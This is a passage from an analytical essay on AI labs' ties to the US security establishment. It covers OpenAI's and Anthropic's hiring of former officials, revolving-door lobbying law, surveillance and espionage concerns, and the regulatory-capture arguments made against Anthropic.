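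OpenAI intends to apply the principles case by case and build up precedent, as courts do. It plans to share what it learns with its staff, within legal and security limits. The principles do not provide for an outside panel to review OpenAI's decisions, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether the precedents had loosened over time.

OpenAI's position is that outside scrutiny should come from government. In August 2026 it announced $5 million in training, technical support and product credits for the public bodies that oversee national security agencies. Over the following year it also planned to test tools that would let authorised reviewers reconstruct how AI had contributed to an official decision by examining the model's inputs, outputs and use of other software. The reviewers would keep control of the evidence and findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national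 security* (2026) stated that the company does not and should not oversee the government.

This could be useful because inspectors and congressional staff often lack the technical knowledge to question an agency about its AI. But the sum is small compared with a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and some of it comes as credits that would introduce the overseers to OpenAI's products. OpenAI has promised to make the tools work with other companies' models "where feasible".

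### Anthropic's recruits outside the council

Anthropic also hired individual former officials. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, was its head of national security by July 2025, before the company announced its advisory council. Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) records a panel with Chhabra and Mulligan, his nearest counterpart at OpenAI.

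Chris Liddell, the most powerful of Anthropic's later recruits, joined the board of directors on 13 February 2026. He had been deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and run a White House council on modernising government technology. He had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) emphasised his part in General Motors' share sale. Anthropic listed its own shares nine months later, so it probably recruited him only partly for his government experience. Anthropic praised his record across technology, public service and governance.

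Liddell's seat is presumably one of the four that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills, since the other three directors are the two Amodeis and an investor. If so, Richard Fontaine, as a trustee, took part in choosing him.

James Baker became Anthropic's "strategist-in-residence" in May 2026, while federal agencies were removing the company's products. His job is to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. From 2015 to 2025 he led the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, which studies long-term military and technological change. The Trump administration closed the office in March 2025 and restored a smaller version that October.

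In Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, Baker said that people were giving too little thought to AI systems that improve themselves, and that the greatest risk was to "the long-term viability of present institutions". This research agenda could influence how Anthropic's leaders think, but it gives him no evident power over what the company sells or to whom.

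Teresa Carlson, by contrast, runs part of the business. In July 2026 she became Anthropic's first global head of public sector, in charge of its strategy for government customers. She is not a former official, judging by the career described in *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head* (Petersen, 2026). She ran federal sales at Microsoft for a decade and then founded Amazon Web Services' public-sector unit.

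### A council or single appointments

A council gives a company a wider range of experience than one recruit can. Anthropic's members know defence budgets, intelligence law, nuclear security and cyber operations, and most could not have joined its staff without giving up other posts. The council also lets Anthropic show that it has friends in both parties, which could protect it when a different party takes power. OpenAI also has people from both sides. Driscoll served under Trump, and Mulligan was the first person Barack Obama hired for his Senate campaign. But OpenAI recruited them separately and for different jobs, so the political balance is less obvious.

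Individual appointments can carry authority. Nakasone and Liddell vote on their companies' decisions, and Mulligan and Carlson deal with government customers daily. But a company that relies on individual appointments depends more on each person's judgment and standing. For example, Driscoll's quarrel with Hegseth would matter less if Driscoll were one of eleven advisers.

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day that Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon. The terms explain this better than OpenAI's recruits do. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic did not accept similar wording. By then Anthropic also had its eleven advisers, a former National Security Council official on its staff and a former deputy White House chief of staff on its board.

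## The arguments over ties to the security state

Critics with opposing politics object to the labs' dealings with government. Left-wing and civil-liberties writers think the labs are joining the "security state", their term for the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic of manipulating government for commercial gain.

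### Selling what officials learned in office

People who run an army or an intelligence agency learn its plans, its budget and who makes its decisions, all at public expense. The conflict-of-interest argument is that labs hire them for this knowledge and their contacts, and that this harms the public. Agencies may favour a company because they trust its representative, and officials still in office may be lenient with a company they hope to join. The argument also depends on existing law being too weak to prevent this.

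Rogelberg reported that Gwanhoo Lee, the American University professor who saw a trend in OpenAI's hiring, thought Dan Driscoll's new job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. The Next Web (2026) raised a similar concern about Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI after writing much of the administration's AI plan.

Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group campaigns to keep them out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. Its count omits Trump appointees such as Driscoll, so the total number of former officials in the industry is higher. A count of hires can't show that any agency favoured a lab.

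Two federal laws limit what officials may do after leaving office. 18 U.S.C. 207, a criminal statute, applies across government. Section 1045 of the defence act for fiscal 2018 adds a stricter cooling-off period for senior Pentagon officials, during which they may not lobby certain parts of government.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207: matters the person worked on | All former executive-branch employees | Contacting any agency or court on someone else's behalf about the same contract, case or other matter between specific parties | Permanently |
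| Section 207: matters under the person's responsibility | All former executive-branch employees | The same contacts, about matters pending under the person's responsibility in the final year | Two years |
| Section 207: senior officials | Senior appointees, generals and admirals | Contacting their former department or agency for someone who wants official action, on any subject | One year |
| Section 207: the most senior officials | Cabinet members and a few others | The same contacts, and contacts with top appointees elsewhere in the executive branch | Two years |
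| Section 207: senators | Former senators | Contacting members or staff of Congress for someone who wants official action | Two years |
| Section 1045 | Generals, admirals and equivalent Pentagon civilians | Lobbying senior officials about Pentagon business, or preparing such lobbying for others | One or two years, depending on rank |

Section 207 mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government, not the advice they give others. The regulation on the permanent ban, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, allows a former employee to help someone else as long as the help doesn't involve communicating with or appearing before a government employee. A former official who may not call an old colleague about a contract she negotiated may still coach the person who makes the call. The permanent ban also covers only matters between specific parties, so it doesn't apply to a general policy such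 as Driscoll's push for commercial software. Some part-time officials have even more freedom, because the one-year ban exempts temporary employees who served fewer than 60 days in their final year, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile.

These limits on lobbying do not prevent former officials from serving on an advisory council. When Anthropic announced its council in August 2025, Jill Hruby, David Cohen and Christopher Fonzone had been out of office for seven months. They could not yet lobby their old agencies, and Jon Tester could not lobby Congress until January 2027. All four could still advise Anthropic on how to approach those institutions.

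Section 1045 is stricter than section 207 about advice. According to *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers behind-the-scenes research and advising as well as direct contact. It also applies to the whole Pentagon, whereas section 207 can be limited to the part where someone worked. But former officials can still lobby Congress and some officials outside the Pentagon, according to the legal blog Inside Political Law (2018).

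DeLacy (2018), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reads the two-year ban as applying to civilians at level III of the federal executive pay scale or above. The secretary of the Army is at level II, so Driscoll's ban should last until about September 2028. Until then, he may explain to OpenAI's engineers what soldiers need, but he may not help draft a pitch to a Pentagon under secretary. The two are hard to separate in practice because the definition quoted by POGO, a watchdog that supported the rule, covers background work "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts". If general advice from Driscoll turned up in a sales pitch a month later, an investigator would have to show what Driscoll had intended when he gave it.

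The House, also concerned about compliance, proposed requiring contractors to state in their bids that the former officials they pay obey the lobbying restrictions, according to Wifcon, a site on federal contracting. OpenAI gave Driscoll's job a "particular focus" on US allies. That may be because these rules are less of an obstacle to working with allies, but his experience in Ukraine may explain the focus equally well.

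None of these cooling-off periods applies to people still in office. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, for example, were serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission when Anthropic named them to its council. Anthropic has advocated strong controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. If the commission considered recommending such controls, a commissioner who advises Anthropic could see the draft early, raise the company's arguments and vote on the result. Anthropic's lobbyists could then cite the report to Congress as the view of an independent public body.

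There is no public evidence that either man has done this. The commission has twelve members, chosen by congressional leaders of both parties, and its recommendations are not binding. It was also hawkish on AI before Anthropic had a council. But recusal, the usual remedy, would work poorly here. Paul Christiano's recusal at the Commerce Department, which Financial News (2026) also reported, is workable because it concerns particular companies' models. Chip controls affect every lab, and a commissioner who avoided the subject would miss much of the commission's work.

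Conflicts of interest can also arise when executives enter government. In 2025 the Army gave posts to technology executives including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who kept that job. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk.

The weakest premise is that agencies reward labs for hiring former officials. Anthropic had plenty of them and still lost the Pentagon's business, and Driscoll had fallen out with the defence secretary. But this evidence comes largely from one unusual defence secretary, and it is little help in judging whether officials go easy on a future employer, which would be much harder to detect. The claim that the law does not cover a lot of paid advice is well supported.

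### Surveillance and foreign spies

Soon after OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024, Stavroula Pabst made the surveillance argument in Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine. OpenAI's policies prohibited using its products for communications surveillance, but Pabst doubted that this would mean much with Nakasone on the board. She also saw the appointment as a step towards more military business. Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass collection programmes in 2013, called the appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (quoted in Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*).

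People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, so the concern about OpenAI's records is reasonable. The objection to Nakasone himself also depends on whether his career makes him untrustworthy with those records and whether his board seat makes it easier for the government to get them.

His record gives critics some support. He took over the agency in 2018, after Congress had ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden exposed. But in December 2023 he confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency bought commercial records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant. These records show which computers communicated, not what people wrote. Dario Amodei later gave this kind of purchase as a reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

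The premise about access is weaker, because investigators and intelligence agencies can serve OpenAI with a warrant or another legal order for a user's conversations without having an ally on its board. A director could still have a small effect, since the board can influence how long OpenAI keeps conversations and how hard it fights a doubtful order. Secrecy rules might prevent users from learning about those decisions.

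OpenAI answered that it needed Nakasone's help against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Associated Press, 2024). Evidence for that threat has grown since he joined. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that foreign governments or competitors could pressure people it had already hired.

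OpenAI hired from the CIA and made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It also closed off parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic recruited intelligence veterans for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. These measures protect secrets, but monitoring employees for spying could also make it harder for them to raise concerns outside the company.

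US agencies and former officials have given similar warnings. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused China-based companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Many of these witnesses come from the same security community as the people the labs are hiring. Witnesses at a House hearing on China in June disagreed somewhat, with some cautioning against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

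The threat of distillation is a weak argument for appointing an intelligence chief, because a rival can distil a public model by asking it a very large number of questions, and the defence is mostly to spot suspicious accounts. False job applicants and the theft of model weights are closer to an intelligence officer's expertise, but OpenAI could get most of that expertise from an employee such as Mahairas or a consultant such as Rob Joyce. A board member can also insist that executives spend enough on security. This is a reasonable argument for Nakasone's appointment, but it does not address the doubts about his attitude to privacy.

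### Who decides what benefits humanity

Jacob Davis's argument in Jacobin is more about Anthropic's purpose than its contracts. The company is legally committed to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a vague phrase whose meaning depends largely on who interprets it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board, and the registration statement lists national security among the trustees' fields of expertise. The trustee Richard Fontaine runs a think tank and is also the North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for officials, executives and academics. Davis sees this as a growing union of Anthropic, effective altruism and the security establishment, with the danger that "humanity" comes to mean the United States and its allies.

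In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and he wants the public to take ownership of the companies.

A common reply is that advisers have no vote, which holds for the council but not for Fontaine's role as a trustee. The better reply is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered heavily for it. 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) defends that refusal and notes that OpenAI, Microsoft and conservative technology experts backed the case against the designation. A company controlled by the security establishment would be unlikely to have accepted that designation to keep two restrictions. The former officials' March letter to Congress also showed that the establishment was not united against Anthropic.

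The refusal therefore refutes the strong claim that the security establishment controls Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence against Davis's claim about how the company understands its purpose. In the statement in which he refused, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries". He offered to keep supplying the Pentagon on "expansive terms", with only the two restrictions, and to help it develop more reliable autonomous weapons. US forces had already used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to reporting cited by Scientific American.

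Amodei ruled out mass surveillance of Americans but supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so his limit on surveillance doesn't cover most of the world's people. It doesn't fully protect Americans either. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, explained to Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that large-scale collection against foreign targets also picks up Americans' communications, because they travel over the same global networks.

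Toh's main criticism applies whoever sits on a lab's board. He thinks Congress should set substantive rules for military AI, and that the dispute showed the limits of "leaning on a company" to enforce constitutional restrictions on the Pentagon. On the same programme, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations raised a difficulty that a board full of civil-liberties lawyers would also face. She doubted that Anthropic could tell whether its software was helping with mass surveillance, since data brokers and other suppliers might be using it.

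The weakest part of Davis's argument is the suggestion that people like Fontaine brought these views to Anthropic. In 2023, two years before Fontaine joined the Trust, the researcher Jack Poulson found a leaked booklet that placed Anthropic staff at a closed workshop with senior CIA officials, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic's leaders more likely chose Fontaine because they already agreed with him about the importance of American leadership in AI. Davis's criticism still largely holds, because a trustee who shares management's assumptions is unlikely to challenge them.

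OpenAI's experience suggests that challenges to these ties may come from people other than former security officials. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons in its Pentagon deal (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). None of the former security officials at OpenAI is known to have left over the deal.

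### Sacks and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that he was answering an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

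Sacks argued that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, which frightens legislators into passing rules that a rich lab can afford to follow and a startup can't. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a longer rebuttal a week later. Reid Hoffman also defended the company, but his firm had invested in it. Sacks was himself a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make their money from startups.

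Anthropic did support regulation. It opposed a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws for a decade, and it was the only major lab to back California's SB 53, a transparency law (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). But the weakest premise in Sacks's argument is that regulation harms startups. SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and very few startups. Sacks could reply that differing laws in many states would eventually burden small companies too, but that objection applies to state regulation generally and does not show that Anthropic benefits from it.

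Anthropic's bipartisan council doesn't answer Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking commercial advantage would want friends in both parties. The council, which was seven weeks old when he attacked the company, is relevant mainly to his separate complaint that Anthropic presented itself as a "foe of the Trump administration". Its lack of second-term Trump appointees weakens it as a response even to that complaint. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on its own federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms, among them the Trump-linked Ballard Partners, another $1.54 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on its own lobbying and $660,000 on outside firms.

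A year after Sacks's attack, a leaked document showed that Anthropic had drafted its own federal AI bill, which would have overridden much state law. The leak supported his charge better than the evidence he had offered. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it would be better than passing nothing. The draft fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic wants as much state regulation as possible, but it does show the lab trying to write the rules that would govern it. Anthropic's council includes two former senators and two former senior congressional aides who know how such a bill becomes law.
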